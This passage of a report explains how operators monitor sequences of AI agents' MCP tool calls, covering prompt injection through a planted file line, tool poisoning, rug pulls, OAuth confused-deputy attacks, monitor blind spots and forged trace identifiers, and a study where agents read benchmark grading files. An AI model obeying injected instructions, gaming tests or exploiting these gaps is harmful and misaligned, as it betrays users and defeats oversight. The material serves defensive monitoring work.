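# Monitoring sequences of tool calls by AI agents for security and intent inference

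## How AI agents call external tools

An AI agent is a language model plus software that lets the model act. The model reads a request, picks an action such as opening a file or sending an email, reads the result, and picks the next action, until the work is finished or someone stops it. Each action is a tool call, a structured request, with a tool name and arguments, to run a function outside the model. People who run agents monitor these calls to catch misuse and to work out what an agent is trying to do. Checking calls one at a time often isn't enough, because an attacker can spread a harmful plan over several calls that each look ordinary.

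Without tools, a model can only produce text, and a person has to carry out whatever the text proposes. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* describes the user of such a model as its "hands", opening the calendar and creating the ticket one step at a time while the model guesses at what happened. Tools let the model carry out these steps itself. Monitoring is needed largely because no person is then there to notice when a step looks odd.

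### One call from start to finish

Suppose an office worker asks an agent to email a visitor the guest wifi password, which is in a file called guest-info.txt. The model can't open files by itself. A common way to give it access is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024.

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among three components. The host is the AI application that the person uses, and it runs the model and enforces the rules. The server is a program that offers tools, either on the same machine or on the internet. The client is a part of the host that connects to exactly one server, so a host with three servers runs three clients. The base specification, Model Context Protocol (2026), requires every message between clients and servers to use JSON-RPC 2.0, an older convention for calling a function in another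 program by sending it a short structured text.

The client first asks the server what it offers:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/list"}
```

Cut down to a single tool, the reply looks like this:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "result": {"tools": [
  {"name": "read_file",
   "description": "Return the text of a file in the shared folder",
   "inputSchema": {"type": "object",
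                   "properties": {"path": {"type": "string"}},
                   "required": ["path"]}}]}}
```

The host puts this list into the model's context, meaning all the text the model has in front of it when it produces its next words. The user's request is in there too. The model never sees the tool's code, only the description and the schema, which sets out the arguments the tool accepts. From these it writes a call. The host may apply its own rules at this point or ask the user for approval (who gets to trust whom is a subject of its own), and then the client sends the call:

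```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 8, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "read_file",
            "arguments": {"path": "guest-info.txt"}}}
```

The server opens the file and sends back its text under the same id. The host adds that text to the context and runs the model again. Because the password is now in the context, the model can write a second call, this time to a tool named `send_email` on another server. The call contains the visitor's address and the line "The password is bluebird-42." Once the mail server confirms, the model reports to the user and stops calling tools. The loop is the same however many calls the job takes, and every result can change what the model does next.

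Real messages are a little fuller than these. Each request also carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities, for instance. A few other features in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) matter to anyone who later reads a log of calls:

- When a tool fails, the client should pass the error back to the model so that it can correct itself and try again. A perfectly healthy piece of work can therefore contain a run of failed calls.
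- A server can answer that it needs more input, such as a username. The client then repeats the call under a new id with the answer attached, and one action leaves two requests in the log.
- Tool names need to be unique only within a server. Two servers may each offer a tool called `search`, and a log that keeps the tool name but drops the server's identity mixes them up.

Servers can also offer resources and prompts. A resource is data for the application to pull into the context, such as a document or a database record. A prompt is a template for a request, which a user typically picks from a menu. Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) describes skills, which arrived in Claude as a public beta in November 2026. Skills are written guidance on how to use a server's tools, and the model loads them when it needs them. Only tools act on the outside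 world, but resources, prompts and skills end up as text in the same context, so they can influence which tools the model calls.

Under this design, the host also keeps the full conversation and sends each server only what it needs for its own part. In the wifi example, the file server receives no information about the email, and the mail server receives none about where the password came from, while the host has both pieces of information.

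### Where MCP came from and how far it has spread

Before MCP, application makers could already connect models to tools, but most connectors were specific to one vendor. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) presents MCP as a response to the need for a custom implementation for every new data source. Connecting five applications to twenty data sources this way can take a hundred connectors. With a shared standard, it takes twenty-five implementations, one for each application and one for each source.

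The Anthropic engineers David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers created the protocol. In December 2025 Anthropic gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after many open-source projects. By October 2026 the fund had 305 member organizations (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). In *Two Years of MCP Builders*, Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026) counted more than 2,500 contributors to the protocol.

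Most adoption figures count downloads of the software development kits (SDKs), the code libraries developers use to build clients and servers. At the time of the donation, the project's announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2025) reported over 97 million downloads a month. The maintainers' July 2026 release post (Model Context Protocol, 2026) reported close to half a billion a month across the main SDKs, while Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), published the same day, gave the more conservative figure of "over 400 million". The newest figure, from November 2026, is Anthropic's count of more than 700 million a month, reported in *Anthropic's MCP Passes 700 Million Monthly Downloads* (Faisal, 2026).

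Downloads are a loose measure of use, because automated build systems fetch the same library repeatedly and a developer may download an SDK and never connect anything. Counts of actual calls would be better, and a few exist. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that tool calls through OpenAI had reached 98 times their January level by August, and the email service Resend passed a million calls in one month. The multiple of 98 depends heavily on how low the January count was, but growth on that scale is hard to explain by build systems.

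The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025, links agents to each other, whereas MCP links an agent to its tools. An agent publishes a card listing its abilities so that other agents can hand it work. According to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026), over 150 organizations back the project, which now belongs to the same foundation as MCP.

### Sessions, records and monitors

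A session is all the calls an agent makes in one piece of work. We define the term here because MCP no longer does. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records that the July 2026 revision removed sessions from the protocol. A session record is the ordered list of a session's calls, with their arguments and results if they were kept. Papers also call it a trace or a trajectory. The record for the wifi request has two entries, one for reading guest-info.txt and one for emailing the visitor.

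A per-call check is a safeguard that judges one tool call without the calls before it. If it checks only the second entry, it detects a password being emailed to an address outside the company. It can block the email, which would frustrate users if the email is legitimate, or allow it and risk a leak. A session-level monitor judges a call, or the whole session, from the session record. Here, the record shows that the password came from a file meant for guests, so the email is fine. If the agent had found the same string in admin-passwords.txt instead, the email could have been identical, but the right decision would have been to block it.

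Per-call checks are still useful. Some calls, such as one that deletes a company's only backup, should be stopped regardless of what came before them, and a check that needs no history is simpler to build. Session-level monitors are worth the extra effort when the meaning of a call depends on earlier ones.

How much a monitor can infer also depends on what the record contains. Metadata includes details such as the tool name and the length of the response, while content is the text of the arguments and results. In metadata alone, the harmless wifi session and the one that leaks an administrator's password look the same, because both show a file read followed by an email. The file's name would distinguish them, but it is an argument and so counts as content. Metadata is easier to collect, though, because since the July 2026 revision, requests over the web have carried the tool name in a header,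 which a network gateway can read without opening the message body.

### Prompt injection and how researchers score detectors

Someone else who can edit guest-info.txt could add a line telling any AI system that reads the file to also send the staff directory to an outside address. The host puts this line into the model's context along with the rest of the file, and the model may follow it. This is called prompt injection, in which instructions planted in content an agent reads redirect it from what its user asked. It works because the user's request and the file's contents reach the model as text in the same context, and models do not reliably keep the two apart.

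To test a detector of such attacks, researchers run it on sessions they know to be attacked or harmless and count its alerts. The counts below are an invented example for a detector run on 1,000 sessions.

| Illustration (invented counts) | Attacked | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of attacked sessions that the detector flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless sessions that it flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is only 16 of 65, or about 25%, so about three out of four alerts lead someone to investigate a harmless session.

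The low precision comes from the attack rate, the share of all sessions that are attacked, which is 2% in the table. The relation is

precision = (recall × attack rate) ÷ (recall × attack rate + false positive rate × (1 − attack rate)).

If half the sessions in a test set are attacked, the same detector's precision rises to about 94%, even though the detector hasn't changed. Many test sets contain a far higher share of attacks than ordinary work does, so a precision figure means little without the attack rate.

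Some studies report false positives per session and others per action, and these rates differ greatly. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions, and its errors are independent, a harmless session of 50 calls has about a 40% chance of raising at least one false alarm.

Many detectors give each session a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which a session triggers an alert. AUROC measures how well the scores rank sessions, independent of that threshold. It is the probability that a randomly picked attacked session scores higher than a randomly picked harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, if two attacked sessions score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the attacked session scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.83. Unlike precision, AUROC doesn't change with the attack rate. But it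 averages over all thresholds, including those that would produce more alerts than an operator could handle, so a detector with a high AUROC can still miss most attacks at the false positive rate its users would tolerate.

### Three things called intent

Work on monitoring often promises to infer intent, and the word covers at least three different things.

The user's intent is what the user asked for, in this case an email with the guest password. A monitor can often read it directly from the request, though requests tend to be vague and leave many steps unmentioned. The agent's intent is whatever its calls are working towards. An observer has to infer it from the calls and any reasoning the model writes down. (Intent here requires only that the calls tend towards a result, not that the model has aims in some deeper sense.) An outsider who has influenced the agent or the user also has an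 intent. Whoever edited guest-info.txt wants the staff directory. The planted line may reveal this if the monitor sees it, but the record doesn't show what else the outsider plans to do with the directory.

An agent normally pursues what the user asked for. In a prompt injection attack, an outsider redirects the agent to a different goal, but the user's request stays the same, so a monitor can look for tool calls that don't match the request. An agent can also make such calls by mistake, for example by emailing the staff password. A mismatch is therefore evidence that something has gone wrong, but only weak evidence of who caused it.

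An agent that does as it was told can also make calls that match the request even when the request itself is harmful. A dishonest employee can ask the agent for the staff directory, or an outsider can talk an honest employee into asking for it.

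## Security boundaries in the Model Context Protocol

Whenever a message passes between the user, the host, the model, a server and the systems behind a server, the receiver has to decide how far to trust it. The MCP specification covers some of these decisions and leaves the rest to developers. In its rules, MUST marks a requirement, SHOULD marks a recommendation that a developer may set aside for a good reason, and MAY marks a free choice. The specification is good evidence of how conforming software behaves, but any particular server may not conform, because nothing in the protocol stops a careless or hostile developer from ignoring the rules.

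### The user and the host

The user has to trust the host almost completely, because the host decides what appears on the screen and acts with the user's permissions. The user sends the host requests and approvals, and the host sends back answers and prompts for approval.

Consent has been a principle of the protocol since its first specification, which required users to consent explicitly to all data access and operations (Model Context Protocol, 2024). The March 2025 version, reproduced by Glama (2025), also required hosts to obtain explicit consent before invoking any tool. However, the current tools page of the Model Context Protocol specification only recommends that a person always be able to deny a call and that applications show confirmation prompts, and it mandates no particular form of interaction. One host may ask about every email, while another asks once and remembers the answer.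 An approval in a session record may therefore mean that the user reviewed that specific call, or that a setting they chose months earlier approved it automatically.

### The host and the model

The model has no permissions of its own. The host carries out the model's calls with the user's permissions or the host's. The model receives the user's request, the tool descriptions and the results of earlier calls in one context.

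These texts come from people with different authority. In the wifi example, the employee is entitled to direct the agent, the developer of the file server is entitled only to explain what `read_file` does, and whoever last edited guest-info.txt isn't entitled to direct anything. The model is a weak point because it doesn't reliably follow these limits, yet any call it writes runs with the employee's permissions, whichever text prompted it. Someone who can only edit a shared file can therefore get an email sent from the employee's account.

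Better authentication wouldn't fix this, because a correctly identified, uncompromised file server can still return a file with a planted line in it. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, lists the failure to distinguish input from instructions as a separate threat category from weak authentication and missing access control.

The specification's protections at this boundary are all recommendations, marked SHOULD. Clients should validate tool results before passing them to the model, and should show the user a tool's inputs before calling the server, so that the user can spot data that shouldn't be sent. Validation works well for checking structure. If a server has declared that a tool returns a number, the client can reject a paragraph. But a file reader returns text, so an instruction planted in a file would pass validation.

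### Clients and servers

A server can run on the user's own machine or somewhere on the internet, and the trust involved is quite different.

The host starts a local server as an ordinary program and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output (stdio). Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that such a server runs with the same privileges as the client. A malicious server can therefore read the user's files without the model calling a tool, and a session record would not show it. A client that offers one-click installation MUST first show the user the exact command it is about to run. Clients SHOULD also confine the server to a sandbox where it can reach only selected files and networks.

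A remote server is a network service, and here the client and server can use OAuth, a standard through which a user grants a program limited access to an account without handing over the password. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), authorization is optional for MCP as a whole, and implementations that use the web SHOULD follow the OAuth rules. Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, walks through a case in which an assistant fetches a document from a company file store that it has never contacted before:

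1. The client sends its request without credentials. The server refuses and points to a document that names the authorization server it trusts, a separate service that handles logins.
2. The client opens the user's browser at that authorization server, where the user logs in and consents.
3. The authorization server sends a short code back through the browser to the client's return address.
4. The client exchanges the code for an access token, and attaches the token to every later request.

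The token carries the user's permissions, limited to named scopes such as reading files. If the client tries to do more, the server can refuse and name the missing scope, which the client can then request. This keeps permissions narrow only if the server's developer divides them sensibly. When a refusal names no scope, the client falls back to requesting every scope the server advertises, so if the developer advertises all of them, the client will often end up with full access.

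Servers and clients should not trust each other's messages without checking them. Servers MUST validate tool inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitize outputs. Clients MUST treat annotations, which are optional statements about a tool's behavior, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Implementers have to decide for themselves which servers to trust. A host can't distrust a tool's description in the same way, because the model needs to read it to use the tool.

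### One server and another

The protocol provides no channel between servers. It also keeps their credentials separate. The client names the intended server when it requests a token, and a server MUST reject any token issued for a different server.

Data can still pass between servers through the model, as the guest password does when the model copies it from the file into the email. Instructions can pass between servers the same way. A description supplied by a weather server is in the model's context along with the mail tool, and can change how the model uses that tool. Every request in such an attack carries a valid token for the right server, so the authorization rules allow it.

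The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol made the state passed between tool calls more explicit. A server that needs to remember something between calls, such as the contents of a shopping cart, now returns an identifier called a handle, and the model passes the handle back as an ordinary argument. In their post on the release candidate, the protocol's maintainers list models' ability to combine handles across tools as an advantage. However, a handle can leak, or an attacker can guess it. Under the specification, servers MUST NOT treat possession of a handle as proof of identity. A server without authentication has few other ways to identify a caller, so the specification advises such servers to use long random handles that expire.

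### The server and the systems behind it

Many servers provide access to another service, such as a calendar or a code host, and act there with permissions that a user has delegated to them. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found this arrangement in 81 of the 119 OAuth servers tested in depth.

An MCP server that connects clients to another service can create a confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The MCP guidance describes a case in which the server uses the same identity with the other service, such as a calendar, for all its clients. When a user approves that identity, the calendar's login page records the approval in a browser cookie. An attacker then registers a new client with the MCP server, using the attacker's own return address, and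 sends the user a link. When the user opens it, the login page finds the cookie and skips the consent screen. The authorization code goes to the attacker, who can then use the calendar as that user. To prevent this, the MCP server MUST obtain the user's consent for each client registered this way before forwarding the user to the calendar service.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids a server from passing the client's token to the service behind it. The server must obtain a separate token, which stops credentials from leaking along the chain. The calendar's logs then correctly record the MCP server as the caller, so an investigator who wants to know which agent moved a meeting, and in which session, also needs the MCP server's records.

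An agent that obeys a planted instruction is also a confused deputy in the wider sense, because it uses the user's authority to act for whoever planted it. Consent screens and separate tokens do not address this version of the problem.

### Tool poisoning and changed definitions

In tool poisoning, someone who controls a tool's definition puts instructions to the model in the description or another field. The model receives this text before it makes any calls, and may act on it without calling the poisoned tool. A record of only calls and results would then show the odd behavior but not its cause, so a monitor also needs the tool definitions.

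There are only rough estimates of how common tool poisoning is. Hasan and colleagues, cited by Zhou and colleagues, found it in 5.5% of the 1,899 servers they analyzed. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports a July 2026 scan that flagged it in 47 of 414 servers on the public internet, or 11%. The scanner relies partly on matching suspicious phrases, and Padilla treats its counts as estimates. *ChainWatch* (Narayan, Jyoti and Singh, 2026) reports that the attack succeeded 72.8% of the time against OpenAI's o1-mini in MCPTox, a benchmark built on 45 real servers. That model dates from 2024, so the figure is a poor guide to current models.

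An operator can also offer a harmless tool, wait for the user to approve it, and then change its definition. Security researchers call this a rug pull. Narayan and colleagues, who propose a session-level monitor, make two claims about the specification that are relevant to this attack.

The Model Context Protocol gives clients almost no built-in way to detect a changed tool definition. Under the current specification, a server that declares support for change notices SHOULD send them to clients that have subscribed. A notice indicates only that the list of tools has changed, not how, and a hostile operator can choose not to send it. A tool definition contains a name, a description, schemas and a few other fields, but no version number, hash or signature for a client to check against what the user approved.

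A client can still check for changes itself by storing the approved definition and comparing each new copy with it. Padilla's scanner similarly fetched each server's tool list twice, but it compared only names and schemas, so it would have missed new wording in a description. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), a draft specification for a program that sits between clients and servers, includes detection of changed schemas. Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025), in *Systematization of Knowledge*, discuss a stronger approach that attaches cryptographic proof of origin to each definition. Neither comparing definitions nor proving their origin helps if the operator changes the code behind a tool without changing its definition.

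Narayan and colleagues also claim that the specification doesn't require logging of tool calls. This is correct, but clients SHOULD log tool usage for audit purposes, so those that follow the specification's recommendations will have a log. Narayan and colleagues conclude that attacks spread over several calls leave no trace at the protocol level, which is too strong, because the current specification documents optional trace identifiers that can link calls. The Logging feature deprecated in the July revision carried servers' diagnostic messages to clients and was never an audit trail.

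### How authorization tightened

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) began as a way to connect programs on one machine, where the operating system already controls access. Its authorization rules came later. Zhou and colleagues trace the protocol's versions up to November 2025, and its changelog covers the latest version.

| Version | Main changes to authorization |
|---|---|
| 5 November 2024 | No required authentication for remote servers |
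| 26 March 2025 | OAuth 2.1 becomes the framework for servers on the web. Clients must prove that they are the program that started the login (PKCE). Dynamic client registration is a SHOULD |
| 18 June 2025 | Servers publish which authorization server they trust. Tokens name the server they are for, and servers must check this |
| 25 November 2025 | Client ID Metadata Documents become the preferred way for clients to identify themselves, and dynamic registration drops to a MAY. Servers can ask for further scopes as the need arises |
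| 28 July 2026 | Clients must check the issuer of a login response when it is given, and must keep credentials separate for each issuer. Dynamic registration is deprecated |

In PKCE, the client generates a new secret for each login. It first sends only a hash of the secret, then sends the secret itself when it exchanges the authorization code for a token. An attacker who intercepts the code can't use it without the secret.

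PKCE doesn't protect a client against a mix-up attack, in which an attacker who runs one authorization server tricks the client into sending it a code from an honest one. The client sends the PKCE secret along with the code, so the attacker gets both. The maintainers regard this attack as more prevalent in MCP than elsewhere because a typical MCP client deals with many authorization servers over its lifetime.

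Issuer validation helps a client detect a response from the wrong authorization server. Before opening the browser, the client records the expected authorization server, or issuer. When the response arrives, the client compares its issuer with the recorded one, character for character, and rejects any mismatch. It also rejects a response with no issuer if the server has advertised that it includes one. But the specification only recommends that servers include the issuer. If a server neither advertises the feature nor sends an issuer, the client proceeds without the check's protection. The maintainers expect to require the issuer in a future version.

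The protocol now requires a client to store its credentials under the issuer that supplied them and never present them to another issuer. If an MCP server switches to a new authorization server, the client registers again.

Dynamic client registration let any program register with an authorization server and immediately receive an identity. This was convenient because MCP clients and servers often have no prior relationship, but it also let an attacker register a return address they controlled, to which the server would send authorization codes. Zhou and colleagues found that 114 of the 119 servers they tested accepted any return address from an anonymous registrant. Under the replacement, the client's identity is a web address that leads to a document describing the client, so an impostor would need control of that domain. This narrows the gap but doesn't close it, because many clients run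 on the user's own computer, and the document can't prove which program on that computer will receive the code. Dynamic registration also remains available for older systems, since MCP's policy requires at least twelve months between deprecation and removal.

Companies are adding central control on top of these rules. Parecki (2026) listed 34 apps and MCP servers, plus 17 gateways, that had implemented the OAuth draft behind Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an MCP extension that lets an employer's login system control employees' connections.

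### Who may connect, and why a call is made

All these rules determine whether this client may make this kind of request to this server for this user. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the July changes make it less likely that credentials from one trust context will be wrongly accepted in another. This prevents account theft, limits what a stolen token can do, and gives the server a reliable name to log with each call.

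The rules don't cover why the agent makes a permitted call. Suppose the model follows the planted line in guest-info.txt and emails the staff directory to an outsider. The file server receives a valid token with permission to read, and the mail server receives one with permission to send. Both tokens come from the correct issuers, so both servers are right to accept them. Dissanayaka writes of OAuth and a valid grant, "It does not tell you the agent should have wanted it." Under OAuth, the user consents once, when granting access, and the agent may rely on that consent hundreds of calls later for something the user never pictured.

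Narrow scopes reduce the damage. An agent without permission to send mail can't mail the directory to anyone, whatever it has read. Narrow scopes also help with monitoring, because a server can log each request for a wider scope, and a monitor can check whether the user's task called for it. A single scope that covers everything produces no such requests. But an agent whose job is to read files and send email needs both permissions, and no choice of scopes will block only the wrong emails.

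### What deployed servers do

Zhou and colleagues published the largest survey of live servers in this area in May 2026. They gathered 28,715 candidate addresses from two search engines for internet-connected devices, tried to open an MCP connection to each, and confirmed 7,973 live remote servers. Of these, 3,233 (40.55%) exposed their tools with no authentication, 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth, and 2,312 (29.00%) used a fixed token or key. A manual check of 100 confirmed servers found only one that was not a proper MCP server.

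The 40% figure probably overstates the risk, because most of the open servers in a random sample were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. One, however, was a company's internal customer database, and anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

Researchers found at least one flaw in each of the 119 OAuth servers they tested in depth, 325 in all. They tested only servers that supported dynamic registration and had to drop 316 because strict company access controls kept them out, so the remaining servers were probably weaker than average. Some of the flaws may also do harm only when a user clicks a malicious link. The finding is still strong evidence that a server can use OAuth without the developer having implemented it well.

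Padilla reports a higher figure from July 2026, when 380 of 414 audited servers (91.8%) lacked OAuth. Padilla elsewhere calls these servers unauthenticated, but a server without OAuth may still require a fixed token or key. About 70% of the servers in the larger survey also lack OAuth. Padilla's closest equivalent to the 40% figure is from the 21 July scan, in which 106 of 464 servers (23%) let anyone use their tools without a credential. Padilla also excluded servers that answered the opening message with an authentication error, so the sample overrepresents open servers.

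Neither survey covers local servers or servers inside company networks, and neither weights servers by how much people use them. Both predate the revision of 28 July 2026, so they can't show whether its rules have changed anything. In Padilla's repeated scans, 193 of the 464 servers found on 21 July had stopped responding three days later, so a monitor that identifies servers by address alone will soon have an outdated list. If a server doesn't require a credential, its own log can't show whose agent made a call.

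## How separate calls are joined into a session record

A monitor can judge only the record it has. In the wifi example, the mail server's log doesn't show where the password came from, so someone has to establish that the file read and the email belong to the same task. Whether that is possible depends on where the operator records the calls and which identifiers the calls carry.

### Four places to record an agent's activity

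An operator can record activity in the host application, at a gateway, at a single MCP server, or in the operating system of the machine running the agent. A gateway is a program between an agent and its MCP servers, and *GatewayBench* (2026) describes it as a unified endpoint for those servers. The table shows the data available at each point before the operator chooses what to keep.

| Information | Host application | Gateway | Single server | Operating system |
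|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | Yes | Not normally | Not normally | Not from system calls |
| Model's reasoning | If the provider returns it in readable form | Not normally | Not normally | Not from system calls |
| Arguments | All calls | Calls that pass through it | Calls to that server | Partly, as commands and file paths |
| Results | All calls | Calls that pass through it | Calls to that server | Rarely as the model received them |
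| Calls to other servers | Yes | Those behind the same gateway | No | As network connections and new processes |
| Effects on the machine | Only what the results report | Only what the results report | The server's own actions | Yes, including those of child processes |

The host is the best single place to start, because it has the user's request and the calls to every server. However, its record doesn't show what happens inside a call. Suppose an agent runs a helper script that reads the user's private login keys and uploads them. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentSpy* that the agent's own log would contain only the command, not the files or network addresses involved. Some model providers also encrypt the reasoning they return, so the host can record the agent's actions but not its stated reasons for them.

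A gateway covers several servers, but only the calls that pass through it. Commands run in a coding agent's built-in shell bypass the gateway if the shell doesn't use MCP. Some gateways merge all their servers' tools into one flat list and prefix each tool name with the server's identifier, so two tools called `search` stay distinct in the log. Nwodo and Garg (2026), in *Governance as Infrastructure*, say that a gateway should record the calls it refuses, since those never reach a server that could log them.

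A monitor in the operating system can record system calls, the requests that programs make to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. AgentSpy runs an agent in an isolated environment and records the system calls and network traffic of the agent and every process it starts. The monitor needs to cover those processes because a tool call often starts a shell, which then starts the program that does the work. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) notes that a monitor attached only to the agent's main process misses most security-relevant operations.

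Bühler and colleagues ran 77 tasks three times each with three models. Among tasks that passed their tests in all three runs, the agent did things unrelated to the task in 18% of cases and read the benchmark's grading files in 7%. The comparison is with tests of the final result, so these figures don't show how much a good host log would have missed. AgentSpy's general security rules flagged four of five categories of attack, with no false alarms in 50 runs. That is encouraging, but the true false-alarm rate could still be several percent.

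A record of system calls does not show why the agent made them, a limitation that *Agent-Warden* (2026) lists for its own kernel-level tracking. In *AgentSight*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) observe that an agent writing a data analysis script looks the same at this level as a compromised agent writing malware. Their tool therefore also captures the agent's exchanges with the model provider, at the point where the software encrypts and decrypts them. It links each model response to later system calls by process ancestry, timing (a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds) and matching text such as filenames.

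In one test, hidden instructions on a web page led a coding agent to send a system file listing user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and a second language model classified the actions as inconsistent with the agent's stated goal. The test used a single planned attack and had no harmless sessions for comparison, so it shows that the joining can work but gives no recall or false positive rate. Neither AgentSight nor AgentSpy can observe what happens inside a remote server.

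### The session identifier that MCP removed

Until July 2026, an MCP client began with an initialization handshake, a short exchange with the server about protocol versions and capabilities. A server on the web could reply with an identifier, which the client had to repeat in the `Mcp-Session-Id` header of every later request. Local servers never had this header. Vaswani (2026) explains in *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28* that the handshake was mandatory, but developers could choose whether to issue an identifier.

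This identifier linked only the calls from one client to one server, not all the calls in an agent's task. In the wifi example, the file server and the mail server would have issued two unrelated identifiers.

The session identifier was unreliable even for a single server. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the proposal that removed sessions, reports that ChatGPT created a new session for every tool call. Most desktop applications created one at launch and kept it until they closed, and web applications typically created one per page load. Grouping calls by this identifier would have split a ChatGPT conversation into single calls, and might have combined a whole day of unrelated conversations from a desktop application.

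Alexander also cites an automated survey of 1,000 randomly chosen open-source MCP servers, in which 90% didn't refer to the identifier in their application code. A language model classified the code, so the exact share is uncertain, but most servers clearly lost little. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, was among those that did lose something. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, it had adopted session identifiers because its team couldn't otherwise track which clients were making which calls.

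The revision of 28 July 2026 removed both the handshake and the header. Each request now stands alone and carries the details that the client used to send once. The body of the call to read the guest file might now look like this:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 8, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {
   "name": "read_file",
   "arguments": {"path": "guest-info.txt"},
   "_meta": {
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
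     "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {},
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo":
       {"name": "office-agent", "version": "1.0"},
     "traceparent":
       "00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01"}}}
```

The client must include the protocol version and its capabilities in `_meta`. Its name and the `traceparent` field are optional.

A server can't use the connection to group requests, because under Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), clients may mix unrelated requests on one connection and servers must not treat it as a conversation. The `id` is little help either, since it only has to differ from those of the client's other unanswered requests, and a later request can reuse it. If the response stream breaks, the client has to resend the call under a new `id`.

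Servers now issue handles to carry state from one call to the next. These handles appear as ordinary arguments, so a monitor can use them to link some calls. But nothing in a message marks a string such as `bsk_a1b2c3` as the handle of a shopping basket, so the monitor has to infer that from argument names and tool descriptions.

Agents can also deliberately share a handle across sessions. In Alexander's example, one agent creates a basket and passes its handle to several subagents, which each use their own browser and add products to the same basket. A shared handle is good evidence that calls acted on the same object, but the calls may come from different agents, conversations or people.

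### What can still join calls

Several identifiers remain, and each groups calls differently.

| Identifier | Does MCP require it? | Calls it groups |
|---|---|---|
| Trace context (`traceparent`, `tracestate`, `baggage`) | No, but any values present must follow the standard formats | Whatever the host places in one trace, across servers |
| User identity from an access token | Only if the server uses authorization, which is optional | All of one user's calls, whatever the task |
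| Client name and version (`clientInfo`) | No, only recommended | All calls from one application, for any user |
| Application handle | No | Calls that act on the same object |
| The host's own log | No, only recommended | A whole session, if the host stores an identifier for it |

Trace context is the closest replacement for a shared session identifier. It follows the conventions of OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for recording what software does across machines. In the request above, the long part of `traceparent` that begins with 0af7 is the trace ID, which every operation in a trace shares. The shorter part after it identifies the operation that made this request. The `tracestate` field carries extra data for specific tracing products, and `baggage` carries labels that the application chooses, such as a customer number.

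If the host uses one trace ID for both the file read and the email, an investigator with both servers' records can link the two calls, even though the servers never communicate. Model Context Protocol's post on the release candidate (2026) describes a trace that starts in the host and continues through the server to whatever systems the server calls.

This takes some work by developers. According to the documentation for Langfuse, a tracing product, clients and servers produce separate traces by default, and a developer has to pass the context from one to the other. The official Ruby SDK, according to Model Context Protocol's *Server Context*, leaves the three fields intact but doesn't depend on OpenTelemetry, so the developer has to connect those fields to a tracing system. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* is also unfinished. It still has the status "Development",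 and software that follows it may record no prompts or model responses until someone turns that on.

MCP also doesn't define how much work one trace should cover. A host could start a new trace for each user message, which would split a long session across several trace IDs.

Nwodo and Garg warn against treating traces as an audit trail, because operators typically keep only a sample of them, and only briefly. They recommend a durable record for every request that includes the trace ID, the chain of identities from the user through the agent to the software that made the call, the server and tool name, the arguments, and any handles. The record should also include the decision to allow or refuse the call, the basis for that decision, the data the call touched, and the outcome. This is sensible advice, but they illustrate it with a composite company and don't test it.

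A properly checked access token is the most trustworthy identifier a server receives, but one token can cover everything an employee does in a day. A token is even less useful for separating sessions when a company runs all its agents under a shared service account, because every call then appears to come from the same caller. The client's name is self-reported, and the specification advises against relying on it for security decisions.

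A session record can be incomplete if a call has no identifier, or mix several sessions if the identifier is too broad. If the email in the wifi example has no trace context, the monitor can't connect it to guest-info.txt, which explains why a password is going to an outsider. A per-call check has the same problem. If the monitor groups calls by user instead, it may combine the email with the same employee's unrelated reading of admin-passwords.txt that morning and raise a false alarm. Identifiers can also be false, because the `traceparent` format doesn't prove who created them, so a malicious client can place its calls in someone else's trace.

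*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes a deployed system in which agents checked customers' identities for a consumer credit product. The system logged tool calls, but an internal audit found that nobody could trace the logs to the customer decisions they belonged to. The paper recommends tying every event to a case identifier. The team also had to record the messages between agents, because recording model calls alone didn't show which agent had contributed what. This is one team's account of its own deployment, but it suggests that an operator can log every call and still have no session records.

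### A session log for coding agents

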